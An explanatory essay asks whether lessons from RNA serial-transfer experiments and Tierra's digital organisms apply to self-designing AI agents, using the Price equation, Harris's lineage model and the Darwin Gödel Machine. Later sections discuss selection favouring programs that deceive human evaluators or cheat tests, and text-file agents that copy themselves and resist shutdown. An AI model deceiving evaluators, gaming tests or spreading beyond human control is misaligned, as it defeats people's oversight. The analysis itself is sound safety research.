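# Do the lessons of replicator evolution apply to populations of reasoning AI agents?

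## What the replicator experiments found and what selection requires

A replicator is a thing that leaves copies of itself and whose features affect how many it leaves. Genes are the usual example, but RNA molecules in a test tube and short computer programs that write themselves into memory are also replicators. Since the 1960s, researchers have used these molecules and programs to study natural selection in systems much simpler than a living cell. They are unintelligent replicators because they cannot anticipate or plan.

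AI agents may belong on the same list. An AI agent is a model running with instructions, memory and tools to pursue tasks over many steps. Anyone who has an agent's files can start an identical one, and AI systems now help design their successors. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, expects a form of evolution to emerge as this practice spreads, and some of the writers he cites fear that it would favour traits harmful to people. But unlike RNA molecules, agents can plan, make deals with each other and redesign their successors on purpose, and they run only where someone supplies computing power. Whether findings about molecules carry over to agents depends on what the experiments found and under what conditions.

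### RNA in a test tube

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. Its genome is a strand of RNA about 3,600 units long, which encodes the virus's coat proteins and part of Qβ replicase, the enzyme that copies the strand. Sol Spiegelman's laboratory at the University of Illinois had purified the replicase and could copy the viral RNA outside cells. According to the National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969*, in 1965 Spiegelman let RNA replicate in one tube, moved a little of the product to a second, and repeated this fifteen times. Nearly all the RNA in the last tube was newly made, and it still produced virus particles.

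Two years later the laboratory used the same procedure, serial transfer, for another purpose. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) asked what happens to RNA molecules when "the only demand made on them is the Biblical injunction, multiply", and to do so as fast as possible. They put 0.2 micrograms of viral RNA into a quarter of a millilitre of solution containing replicase and the four chemical building blocks of RNA. After 20 minutes at 35°C they moved 0.02 millilitres of the mixture into a tube of fresh solution, where it seeded the next reaction. They continued to the 74th transfer, cutting the time allowed for copying from 20 minutes to 15, 10, 7 and finally 5.

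The time limit favored strands that could be copied quickly, without anyone inspecting the molecules or choosing among them. A strand that the enzyme finished early could serve as a template for more strands before the experimenters drew their sample, so quickly copied strands made up a larger share of each successive drop. The experimenters kept up this pressure by shortening the interval between samples as the population got faster.

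The RNA stopped producing infectious virus after the fourth transfer. By the ninth, Mills and colleagues could find no new RNA of the original size. By the 74th, the molecule had lost 83% of its genome and produced new copies 15 times as fast as the full viral RNA did. Other things being equal, a strand 17% as long should copy about six times as fast. The remaining factor of 2.6 came from faster synthesis per nucleotide, which Mills and colleagues took as a sign that the new molecule also worked better with the replicase.

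The lost sequences were useful in nature, where a virus inside a bacterium needs its coat proteins and its replicase. In the tube, the experimenters supplied the replicase and no strand needed a coat, so a strand that carried the instructions for either took longer to copy and gained no advantage.

A follow-up study showed that selection favored the fastest copier in a given medium, but that what made a replicator fast depended on the medium and wasn't always a shorter length. In *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969) started from the viral RNA and from variants that were already short, and made the medium worse. They cut one building block, CTP, to a hundredth of its normal level. After 40 transfers they had a variant that doubled every 1.16 minutes in this medium, where a fast variant selected under normal conditions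 took 1.81 minutes. The two had the same length, as far as the measurements could tell, and nearly the same chemical composition. In another series they added tubercidin, a compound that interferes with copying, and got a variant that doubled every 2.0 minutes in its presence, where its parent took 4.1. Without the compound both took one minute. Levisohn and Spiegelman concluded that the number of distinguishable variants depended on the experimenter's ingenuity in designing conditions.

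### Programs in a virtual computer

RNA strands in these tubes could do little to each other except compete for enzyme and materials, but programs can interact in more ways. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and die. Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wanted success to depend on the programs' own situation rather than on a scoring rule written by the researcher.

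Tierra's memory, which Ray called the soup, held about 60,000 instructions. Each program occupied a block of it and received short slices of processor time in turn. When the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, mostly the oldest, though errors moved a program closer to deletion. Variation came from random bit flips, which occurred throughout the soup and, at a higher rate, during copying. Ray ran Tierra on a virtual machine, partly for safety, because the programs were only data to the real computer and could not spread beyond it.

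Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions, called the ancestor. Its code finds the markers at its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, reserves a block of that length, and calls a copy procedure that fills the block one instruction at a time. The block then becomes an independent program. Ray had written the ancestor to debug the simulator and had built in only the ability to replicate.

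A parasite is a replicator that spreads by using copying machinery or resources that others supply, without contributing to them. In Tierra, flipping a single bit can create one. The ancestor's copy procedure begins with the marker 1100, and the whole program ends with the marker 1110. A mutation in instruction 42 turns the first marker into the second, so the program locates its end there, calculates its size as 45, and produces offspring consisting of only its first 45 instructions. These do not include the copy procedure, so the offspring cannot replicate alone. However, Tierra protected programs only against being overwritten; any program could read and execute a neighbour's code. When the 45-instruction program searches for a copy procedure, the search continues into nearby memory. If an intact program lies within a few hundred instructions, the parasite runs that program's copy procedure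 to copy itself. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, which is early, since the long runs lasted for billions.

The parasites did no direct damage to their hosts, but they competed with them for space and had the advantage because they were shorter. But once hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copy procedure within reach, so they made errors and died, and the hosts recovered. When Ray grew hosts and parasites together without mutation, their populations rose and fell in linked cycles like those of predators and prey.

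With mutation switched on, a sequence of further types followed:

- programs of 79 instructions that resisted the original parasite, and later a parasite of 51 instructions that got round this resistance;
- hyper-parasites, which captured the processor time of any parasite that ran their code and used it to make more hyper-parasites, until no parasites remained;
- programs of 61 instructions that could replicate only next to others like themselves, because each relied on a neighbour to pass control back to it;
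- cheaters of 27 instructions that sat between two such cooperators and took over the processor as control passed across.

Ray had programmed none of these interactions into the system. All of them descended from one program that did nothing but copy itself.

Tierra also produced faster copiers. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray's longer account of the system, reports that the smallest self-replicating program to evolve had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 processor cycles, 5.75 times as fast as the ancestor, which needed 839. One very long run ended with a 36-instruction program that copied three instructions on each pass of its loop instead of one, a technique programmers call loop unrolling. Its algorithm was more complex than the ancestor's, though the program was less than half as long.

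As with the RNA, whether the programs shrank depended on a setting. Ray could give every program the same slice of processor time, which favours short programs, or scale the slice with the program's length, which can make selection neutral on size or favour long programs. In size-neutral runs, programs stayed near 80 instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800. When Ray favoured large programs, their length passed 23,000 instructions in one run.

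Within the first 100 million instructions, about a dozen size classes of program coexisted more or less persistently, rather than one best program taking over. Parasites helped maintain this diversity. Ray stocked a soup with 20 size classes of non-parasitic programs and turned mutation off, and 8 remained after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the run with one type of parasite added, 16 remained, including the parasite.

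### Three lessons and the conditions behind them

People who apply these results to AI usually draw one or more of three lessons. The first is that where only reproduction counts, faster copiers take over and features that do not help copying disappear. The second is that parasites, variants that use the copying machinery without supplying it, appear early and without anyone intending them. The third is that a population may split into several types that persist side by side, some of them because of what the others do.

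The evidence for these lessons is uneven. Both experiments support the lesson about speed, provided "fastest" means fastest under the given conditions. Only Tierra directly supports the lesson about parasites, but the RNA work points the same way. The shortened strands bound the replicase so well that Levisohn and Spiegelman proposed using them against the virus, in effect as parasites, because they would compete with its RNA for the enzyme and halt its production. Later work suggests that early parasites were common, although Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, also found replicators that evolved slower copying as a defence, which complicates the lesson about speed. The two experiments gave different results on diversity. The RNA product showed two size peaks at the 30th transfer and only one from the 38th on,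 so the population converged, at least in size, in the plain environment of the tube, where strands competed only on speed.

Three conditions lay behind all of this.

Mills and colleagues put fresh enzyme and building blocks into every tube, and Tierra assigned a processor to each new program. The replicators competed for shares of this supply, but they didn't have to maintain it or do anything for the supplier in return.

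The replicators did not make choices. A strand could not decline to be copied or foresee that losing its coat genes would leave it unable to infect. A Tierran parasite's code ran a search that reached a neighbour, without any intent to find a victim. New types came from copying errors, which occurred regardless of whether they would help.

Finally, the set-up rewarded only copying. In the RNA experiment, the experimenter controlled the transfers and their timing, but selected only for speed of reproduction. Ray intervened less, setting the rules for processor time and deletion and leaving the rest to the programs. He was explicit that this was a choice. In the longer account, he wrote that all the work so far had involved "wild" programs that did no useful work, and he proposed as a next step to insert application code into them and allocate processor time according to how well that code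 performed. That proposal is much closer to how companies run AI systems today than Tierra was.

### What selection requires

None of the three conditions appears in the standard definition of natural selection. The version that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles:

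1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heritability: parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations.

The viral RNA met all three requirements. Copying errors produced strands of different lengths, short strands got copied sooner, and copying a short strand produced more short strands. Tierra's programs also met all three.

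Lewontin meant his list to apply at every level of biological organisation, and on its face it applies to AI agents as well. It doesn't require genes, blind mutation or unintelligent individuals. If agents differ, if the differences affect how many copies or successors they have, and if successors resemble their predecessors, then selection occurs, whether or not the agents can think.

In 1985 Lewontin restated the list with a small difference that matters for AI. The third principle became heredity of traits, which in particular requires offspring to resemble their parents. He called the conditions both necessary and sufficient: "Any trait for which the three principles apply may be expected to evolve." The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* advises reading this as an if-then statement, not as a description of actual species. The 1970 wording required inheritance of fitness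 itself. The two versions are nearly equivalent in a stable environment, but they differ when somebody can change what counts as success from one generation to the next. A successor may inherit every trait that made its parent popular when the people who pay for the computers now want something else.

A list of conditions also has no quantities in it, so it can show when selection occurs but not how strong it is or whether something else outweighs it. Biologists use an equation to answer those two questions.

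### The Price equation

George Price published the equation in the early 1970s. It splits the change in a population's average trait value into a part due to selection and a part due to differences between parents and their offspring. The derivation here follows Harris, with simpler notation.

Take a population made up of several types, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each type write down:

- xₙ, the fraction of the population that belongs to type n;
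- zₙ, the value of some trait in type n, such as the share of its resources that it spends on copying;
- fₙ, the fitness of type n, meaning the expected number of copies or successors that one member leaves;
- z′ₙ, the average value of the trait among the offspring of type n, which may differ from zₙ.

A bar marks a population average, so z̄ is the sum of xₙzₙ over all types, and f̄ is the sum of xₙfₙ.

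Types with high fitness contribute more to the next generation. The fraction of the next generation whose parent belonged to type n is

sₙ = xₙfₙ / f̄.

These offspring have the trait value z′ₙ on average, so the average in the new generation is the sum of sₙz′ₙ. Subtract the old average, the sum of xₙzₙ, then add and subtract the sum of sₙzₙ, and the change comes apart into two sums:

Δz̄ = Σ (sₙ − xₙ) zₙ + Σ sₙ (z′ₙ − zₙ).

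Here Δz̄ is the change in the average from one generation to the next, and Σ means "add up over all types". Because sₙ is xₙ multiplied by fₙ/f̄, the left-hand sum equals the covariance between relative fitness and the trait. Covariance measures whether two quantities go together: it is positive if types with more of the trait also tend to have higher fitness, negative if they tend to have lower fitness, and zero if there is no such tendency or if all types are alike. This gives the usual form:

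**Δz̄ = Cov(f / f̄, z) + Σ sₙ (z′ₙ − zₙ)**

The covariance, or selection term, is the part of the change that comes from some variants leaving more copies than others. The remaining sum, or transmission term, is the part that comes from offspring differing from their parents. Harris calls it the mutation term, since in biology those differences usually come from mutation.

The equation is useful for bookkeeping because every influence on the average has to enter through one of its two terms. It does not explain why a type has the fitness it has, and it cannot be used to forecast anything until someone supplies the numbers.

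One special case is worth having. If the trait in question is fitness itself and offspring are exactly like their parents, the transmission term vanishes and the selection term becomes the variance of fitness divided by its average. A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness cannot fall. This is Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, and it is the formal core of the idea that evolution makes replicators better at replicating. The theorem needs faithful copying and fixed fitness values. With substantial mutation the guarantee is gone, and Harris shows that a lineage of self-designing AIs can in principle get less fit indefinitely. (A lineage is a system together with all its copies, modified versions and designed successors.)

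### A worked example

Suppose a population of AI agents contains two types in equal numbers. Type A spends 20% of its resources on getting itself copied and type B spends 60%, so the average is 40%. A has fitness 1.0 and B has fitness 1.5, so the average fitness is 1.25. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

Offspring of A make up 0.5 × 1.0 / 1.25 = 40% of the next generation, and offspring of B make up 0.5 × 1.5 / 1.25 = 60%. If every offspring is a faithful copy, the new average is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 60 = 44%. The selection term is +4 points and the transmission term is zero. As in Spiegelman's test-tube experiment, the population shifts toward those that copy themselves most readily, although no individual has changed.

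Now suppose the parents design their successors, and each successor spends 5 percentage points less on copying than its parent, perhaps because the parents care about other work or were instructed to design them this way. A's successors spend 15% and B's spend 55%. B still leaves more successors than A, so the selection term is still +4, but the transmission term is −5 and the average falls to 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 55 = 39%. Average copying effort therefore falls even though all of Lewontin's conditions hold and selection favours copying effort.

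If copying instead stays faithful but the computers' owners reverse the rewards, A has fitness 1.5 and B has fitness 1.0. A's offspring then make up 60% of the next generation, and the average falls to 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 36%. The selection term is the same size as before but has the opposite sign.

| Case | Selection term | Transmission term | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B favoured, faithful copies | +4 | 0 | 44% |
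| B favoured, every successor designed to spend 5 points less | +4 | −5 | 39% |
| A favoured, faithful copies | −4 | 0 | 36% |

One difference between the terms is larger over many generations than a single step suggests. With faithful copying, selection can only change the proportions of the types that already exist. It would raise the average from 44% to about 47.7% in the next generation, a smaller gain than before, and could never raise it above 60%, B's value. Redesign can take a trait above or below every value in the population. If the designers added 5 points instead of subtracting them, the average would rise to 49%, and more than half of that rise would come from the redesign.

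### Where AI agents enter the equation

Each of the ways in which agents differ from RNA can now go to its place.

Designed variation, meaning changes that a person or an AI makes to a successor on purpose, can give the transmission term its own direction and size. In Spiegelman's tubes and in Tierra, each copying error was small and had no purpose, so any lasting direction had to come from selection among the errors. Harris builds his model on this difference. He replaces random mutation with a branching tree of possible programs, in which each program determines the probabilities of its successors, and a single step may produce a program that has little in common with its parent.

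A population copied exactly from one original has no variance as long as the copies stay alike. If someone starts ten thousand agents from the same files, they all have the same z, and the covariance is zero however strongly the environment rewards copying. In the example, a population of only B stays at 60% whether B's fitness is 1.5 or 15. Copying both A and B exactly preserves the difference between them, and this faithful copying lets the effects of selection accumulate.

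Owners and agreements between agents can change the fitness values. It often makes sense to measure an AI lineage's fitness by the computing power it receives instead of its number of copies. Harris defines fitness as the computing resources that people choose to allocate to each program's descendants. In breeder selection, as with dogs or wheat, people set the criteria and control which systems are copied and run, while in uncontrolled selection nobody controls reproduction and systems spread or vanish by their own success. Writers disagree about which better describes AI development today. An owner can reverse the selection term, as in the table, and agents might be able to change it by agreement. If A and B agreed on a split of computing power that left both with fitness 1.25, the covariance would be zero and the average would stay at 40%, even though the types would differ as much as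 before. Harris's model excludes such agreements because his AIs do not communicate or adjust their designs to what others do.

A result from the replicator experiments transfers to AI agents to the extent that the conditions that produced it hold for them. In the experiments, changing the conditions changed the results without any change to the nature of the replicators. Levisohn and Spiegelman changed the medium and got different molecules. Ray changed the rule for allocating processor time and got programs of 23,000 instructions instead of 22 instructions.

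The Price equation applies trivially to AI agents because it is arithmetic. The lesson about speed applies only if agents differ in how fast they copy, faster copying brings them more computing power, and design changes do not slow copying by more than selection speeds it up. The parasites in Tierra needed a memory in which any program could execute its neighbour's code. If Ray had restricted execution as he restricted writing, the 45-instruction parasite could not have reproduced.

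## Variation by design instead of random mutation

Copying errors supplied all the variation in the RNA experiments and in Tierra. Most such errors do harm, a few help, and selection favors the helpful ones. By contrast, an engineer who builds the next version of an AI agent, or an agent that builds its own successor, chooses changes by design.

A designer can make larger changes than random mutation typically does. A point mutation changes one unit of an RNA strand, while a single revision can give an agent new tools, a new planning procedure and a new memory format. The designer also makes these changes with a goal in mind. The changes are nearly irreversible, too. A later random error can undo a point mutation, but a long series of revisions almost never returns to an earlier version by chance.

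Designers can also reject an idea on paper, or test a draft on ten sample tasks and delete it, so that it never competes with finished agents for computing power. Lessons from use can go directly into the next version. Unlike a blacksmith, whose children don't inherit his muscles, an agent can pass on a file of notes about which commands fail. Biologists call this kind of inheritance Lamarckian.

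In the Price equation, all of this belongs to the transmission term. Researchers have long disputed whether the selection term still accounts for any of the change, beginning with debates over human culture.

### Foresight and clairvoyance

Cultural evolution is the theory that skills, norms and beliefs change through variation, selection and inheritance, with learning from other people in place of genes. Critics object that people plan their innovations, whereas mutations are blind. Mesoudi (2007), in *Foresight in cultural evolution*, replied that these critics confuse foresight with clairvoyance. Inventors with foresight predict which inventions will succeed, but unlike clairvoyants they are sometimes wrong, so inventions still differ in how well they do.

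He added that blind evolution has produced something close to foresight. Starving *E. coli* bacteria raise their mutation rate, which makes a useful mutation more likely when they need one. Rats readily connect an upset stomach with a taste or a smell, but not with a sight or a sound, and this bias usually leads them to the right cause.

Mesoudi's remaining argument is that people are bad at foresight. Thomas Edison meant his 1877 phonograph mainly for office dictation and opposed its use for music. Mesoudi admits that researchers can cherry-pick historical cases like this one. Psychologists also find that people regularly underestimate how long their tasks will take. The philosopher Buskes (2013) likewise holds that guided variation and Lamarckian inheritance make cultural evolution different from biological evolution but still essentially Darwinian.

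Mesoudi concedes that if foresight were perfect or nearly so, every innovation would work at once and selection would have nothing to act on. His defence therefore depends on people's foresight being limited, and AI systems may come to plan better than people do.

Perfect foresight would end selection among designers' mistakes, but selection would still act on differences in their aims. Suppose two designers can both predict exactly how widely any successor would spread. One builds the version that will spread most, while the other builds the version that writes the best software and accepts that fewer people will run it. Neither has made a mistake, yet their successors differ in fitness, and selection favours the lineage that designs for spread.

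### Harris's tree of programs

Harris worked out how large, one-way design steps change the mathematics of selection. His model starts from a single program. When program m runs, it outputs a successor n with probability Qₙₘ, which depends only on m's code. Each successor then outputs successors of its own. The possibilities form a tree because no line of descent ever returns to an earlier program, and even an exact copy counts as a new point on the tree.

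He chose a tree because the space of possible programs is vast. One terabyte of memory can hold any one of about 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion different programs, nearly all of them useless. There is no reason to expect a series of redesigns through that space to settle into the steady mix of types that biological models predict.

People control fitness in this model because they allocate the computing power, but they do not control Q, because each program they run proposes its own successor. In every generation, a program's share of the population grows or shrinks according to its fitness, and its successors divide that share according to Q.

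Harris then needs a measure of how well a whole lineage does in the long run. Start with one unit of program n, and let Zₙ(s) be the total amount of its descendants s generations later. Each generation multiplies this amount by the average fitness of the lineage's members at that time, so

Zₙ(s) = f̄ₙ(0) × f̄ₙ(1) × … × f̄ₙ(s − 1),

where f̄ₙ(t) is the average fitness t generations after n. The lineage exponent is the growth factor per generation on which the lineage settles, if it settles at all:

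**gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞**

A lineage's long-run growth rate can matter more than its present fitness. In a hypothetical case, program K and all its descendants have fitness 1.3. Program L and its descendants have fitness 0.9 for five generations, then find a design with fitness 1.5 and keep it. After five generations, K's lineage is more than six times as large as L's. By the eighteenth generation L's is larger, and K's share then shrinks towards zero. The long-run growth factors per generation, 1.3 for K and 1.5 for L, correctly predict this outcome, while the starting fitnesses predict the opposite.

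A lineage exponent cannot rise from parent to successor, because everything the successor's lineage achieves already counts towards the parent's. When all the exponents exist, evolution in the model weeds out the lineages with lower exponents. In one of Harris's examples, the root program has fitness 1, and every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit. The first step changes fitness by 0.5, the next by 0.25, and so on. A line that goes up every time approaches 2. A line that starts with a step down can never get above 1, so its share of the population shrinks towards zero however well its later members design their successors. Eventually the same happens to every line with even one step down.

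Nothing described so far makes average fitness rise. Harris's simplest counterexample is a chain in which each program designs exactly one successor. Fitness along the chain can follow any sequence, including one that falls towards zero, because only one type exists at a time and there are no competing types to select among. Branching helps only if fitness doesn't decline along at least one branch. If every program designs successors less fit than itself, selection can only favour the fittest of a set that gets worse with each generation.

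Harris grants that such a decline seems counter-intuitive, since a self-designing AI would have little reason to make less intelligent successors. But he points out that a temporary drop may be needed to reach something much better. Biology has a milder version of the problem. Where mutation is frequent, a type on a low, broad fitness peak can outcompete one on a high, narrow peak, because its descendants lose less fitness when they mutate. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect, which biologists call survival of the flattest.

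### Locked copies

Harris found two conditions that stop the decline. Under the weaker one, every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a successor no less fit than itself. Long-run growth is then at least η times f\*, where f\* is the highest fitness that the lineage can reach or approach. If η is 10% and f\* is 2, this minimum is only 0.2, and average fitness may oscillate forever.

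The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as its parent and produces only locked copies with that fitness. If η-locking holds and f\* is finite, average fitness converges to f\*, and almost the entire population ends up with fitness close to f\*.

The proof compares two growth rates. For example, if f\* = 2 and η = 10%, we can pick a threshold just below the maximum, such as 1.9. One group contains all locked lines with fitness above 1.9, and the other contains every other program.

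- Some line in the locked group eventually appears, and from then on it multiplies by more than 1.9 in every generation.
- In the other group, a program with fitness of 1.9 or less multiplies by at most 1.9.
- An unlocked program with fitness above 1.9 can multiply by up to 2. But at least 10% of its successors are locked copies that join the locked group, so it leaves at most 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 behind.

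The other group therefore never grows by a factor of more than 1.9 per generation, and the locked lines outgrow it. The same argument works for any threshold between 1.8 and 2, so average fitness gets arbitrarily close to 2.

Harris also proves that locked copies eventually make up nearly the whole population in this case. Redesign finds the good programs, and lineages that have stopped redesigning keep them unchanged.

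This condition may be hard to meet in practice. An old version's files are easy to keep, but its fitness would hold steady only if the people who allocate computing power kept giving it as much as before, and they may lose interest once something newer exists. The theorem also needs the upper limit on fitness. Without one, a new program can be so fit that its successors far outnumber all the earlier locked copies. If most of those successors have almost no fitness, then so does a large share of the population, and this can happen repeatedly even as average fitness rises without limit.

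### When fitness rewards deception

Convergence on maximum fitness is good news only if fitness measures what people want. Harris considers a case in which it partly doesn't. Each program has two parts, a capability c and a strategy d for deceiving human evaluators, and its fitness is the sum of what each contributes:

f(c, d) = f_C(c) + f_D(d).

The capability and deception parts of fitness evolve independently, so deceptive programs are no better or worse than honest ones at designing capable successors. Under η-locking with a finite maximum, total fitness converges on its highest reachable value. The sum can reach that value only when both parts reach their own maximums, so the population ends up with the greatest reachable contributions from both capability and deception.

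He therefore provisionally recommends that people allocate computing power according to automated tests of performance. Programs may still learn to cheat on the tests, but selection would no longer favour deceiving human judges in particular.

The result depends on how the sum is set up, with deception not reducing capability and evaluators rewarding it. If evaluators caught most deceptive programs and cut off their computing power, the contribution f_D would be highest for programs that don't deceive, and the same theorem would predict honesty. If usefulness to people is a bounded, continuous function of fitness, its expected value converges along with fitness. But convergence of the average doesn't rule out a catastrophe if a single bad program can cause one.

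Harris lists what the model leaves out. Its programs do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to one another's strategies, and the programs and the people who evaluate them do not react to each other's behaviour. A program cannot adapt how it designs successors to the current population or merge its code with another program's. The model does capture large, directed design steps, but these omissions matter a great deal here because a program that cannot look at its competitors before designing a successor has only narrow foresight.

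### An agent that rewrites its own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical system, the Gödel machine, that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. In Mesoudi's terms this is close to clairvoyance, and such proofs are infeasible for practical systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

They began with a simple coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Their system keeps an archive of agents and repeats the following steps:

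1. It picks a parent from the archive. A higher test score raises an agent's chance, and a larger number of working successors lowers it, but every agent that could still improve keeps some chance.
2. A second language model reads the records of the parent's tests and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent writes the change into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the system deletes it. Otherwise it goes on to further tests and joins the archive.

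After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the whole of Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues then disabled parts of the system to see what each contributed. For these tests, they measured Polyglot scores on a subset of tasks, on which the original agent scored 14.0%.

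| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Successors still able to edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Original agent designs every successor | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |
| Newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

The last row is the most direct evidence on whether foresight can replace selection. In that version, the agents still planned their changes, but the only selection was a check that a successor could edit code, and the scores barely changed. Even in the full system, the agents' foresight was not very good, since almost half of the planned changes broke the agent. It was still foresight in Mesoudi's sense, because a language model had read the test records and proposed every change for a reason.

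The version that always bred from the best scorer also did worse than the full system. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents, so a system that selected agents only by current score would probably have dropped the winning line. Program L in the invented case above was in the same situation.

The experiment was limited to language models from 2024 and early 2025, and the agents could change only the code around the model. The researchers fixed the rule for choosing parents, and the agents could not change it. The evolved code also raised the score of another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5% on SWE-bench, but only from 35.6% to 36.8% on Polyglot.

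The deletions in step 4 are selection if deleted drafts count as members of the population. If only agents that pass the test count, the effect of the deletions appears in the transmission term instead, and the surviving successors look better designed. For example, a company that tries a hundred variants in private and releases one will seem to outsiders to be remarkably good at predicting which designs will work.

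### Directed change in two million models

Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish AI models and adapt one another's. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces which models derive from which among 1.86 million on the site. It uses the text describing each model, such as its licence, languages and task, as the model's genes.

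If such families changed by random mutation, siblings should be less alike than parent and child, because a child differs from its parent by one set of changes, while two siblings differ from each other by two independent sets. Laufer and colleagues found instead that, on average, siblings resembled each other more than either resembled their parent. This can happen if the children change quickly and in the same direction, as when developers adapt a multilingual model several times and list each result as English-only.

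Individual traits also changed in consistent directions. About 15% of derived models had a different licence from their parent, and 84% of those changes followed a single ordering of the licences, broadly from restrictive to permissive. The task changed in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes followed a single ordering of the tasks. Descriptions were about half as long as the parent's. Because these comparisons are between parents and their own offspring, the changes belong to the transmission term and don't measure how strongly selection acted at the same time.

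The study's weak point is that it treats models' descriptions as their genes. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and Laufer and colleagues did not examine those. About 30% of derived models have descriptions that mention automatic generation, so some of the similarity between siblings may come from developers using the same software to fill in the same form. The study is good evidence that descriptions change fast and in one direction, but weaker evidence about the models themselves.

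The data also show that developers sometimes merge two or more models into one, though much less often than they adapt a single model. A merged model has several parents, which Harris's tree rules out.

### Agents that consist of text files

The heritable part of an agent can be much smaller than a model. *Personality self-replicators*, a post from March 2026, describes a risk from agents like OpenClaw. A small set of text files defines such an agent, and an open-source framework runs it by calling a language model. It would be quite difficult for current frontier models to copy their own weights out of a company's computers and run them elsewhere. An agent like OpenClaw only has to copy its text files, though it depends more on outside resources because the copy still has to find a language model to use.

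According to the post's forecast, the agents could cause harm comparable to that of computer viruses and be similarly difficult to shut down, but they are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. The forecast also includes a warning that evolution could make the problem escalate quickly once it began.

Such agents would combine the features of designed variation with unusually little effort. A mutation is an edit to a text file, and the agent can make the edit itself, guided by what has worked. If it copies its records along with its instructions, its successors also inherit what it has learned. Improvement is limited because editing the files doesn't make the underlying language model more capable. Within that limit, a new generation could take minutes, and selection would be uncontrolled because no company would decide which variants get computing power.

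### Selection on design habits

People who expect evolution to shape AI agents argue that foresight doesn't replace selection, because the way an agent designs its successors is itself a trait. If some lineages design for their own spread and others don't, those that do will gain share, and the population will end up full of agents that design for spread.

We can test this with the earlier example, in which an agent that spent 20% of its resources on copying had fitness 1.0 and one that spent 60% had fitness 1.5. We assume that fitness rises in a straight line through those points and that two lineages both start at 40%. In the restrained lineage, which makes up 90% of the population, every successor spends 5 percentage points less on copying than its parent. In the spreading lineage, every successor spends 5 points more.

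| Generation | Share of the spreading lineage | Average copying effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 11% | 32% |
| 4 | 17% | 27% |
| 6 | 34% | 30% |
| 8 | 66% | 53% |

The average falls for five generations, but by the eighth it is well above where it started. Selection changed only how many of the designers belonged to each lineage, not what either lineage did. That shift moved the transmission term from −4 points in the first generation to +1.6 in the eighth. So the reply is sound in principle, but design can appear to override selection for some time before the effect of selection shows in the average.

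This requires lineages to differ in their design habits. If the restrained lineage were the whole population, average copying effort would keep falling until it reached zero, and selection could not stop it. A company that develops all its models in one line is in roughly this position, at least among its own models.

Successors also have to inherit the habit, but a designer can change a successor's design habits along with everything else. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could edit their own code but not the procedure that chose parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on automated algorithm design, points to two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the agent can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. This ability could weaken selection on design habits, because a habit that each generation rewrites has no time to become more common. It could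 also give selection more variation to act on. Which effect is stronger depends on how faithfully agents pass on the edited procedure.

Eight generations of text-file agents might take an afternoon, while eight generations of large AI models would take years if each took several months to build. During those years, people could notice the trend and change the rewards.

The experiments support part of the reply. When successors in the Darwin Gödel Machine inherited their parent's improved ability to edit code, 51.3% of the new agents worked, compared with 32.5% when the original agent did all the designing, so at least one aspect of design skill was heritable and affected the results. Researchers have also begun to select for design skill. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system that guides its search by the productivity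 of an agent's clade (the agent and all its descendants). This measure resembles Harris's lineage exponent. But in both systems the agents worked towards test scores that researchers had chosen. Neither experiment tested agents that designed successors to further their own spread, so that part of the reply still rests on theory.

Foresight overrides selection when redesign changes a trait more in each generation than differences in fitness change it back, and when no rival lineage with other design habits can gain share. This is most likely when there are few lineages and few generations, and when someone checks that each successor keeps the intended aim. Foresight reinforces selection when many lineages compete under a standard of success that their designers cannot change, and when design habits pass down reliably. Better foresight then makes evolution faster, because a designer who can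 predict what will spread may achieve in one revision what took Spiegelman's RNA dozens of transfers.

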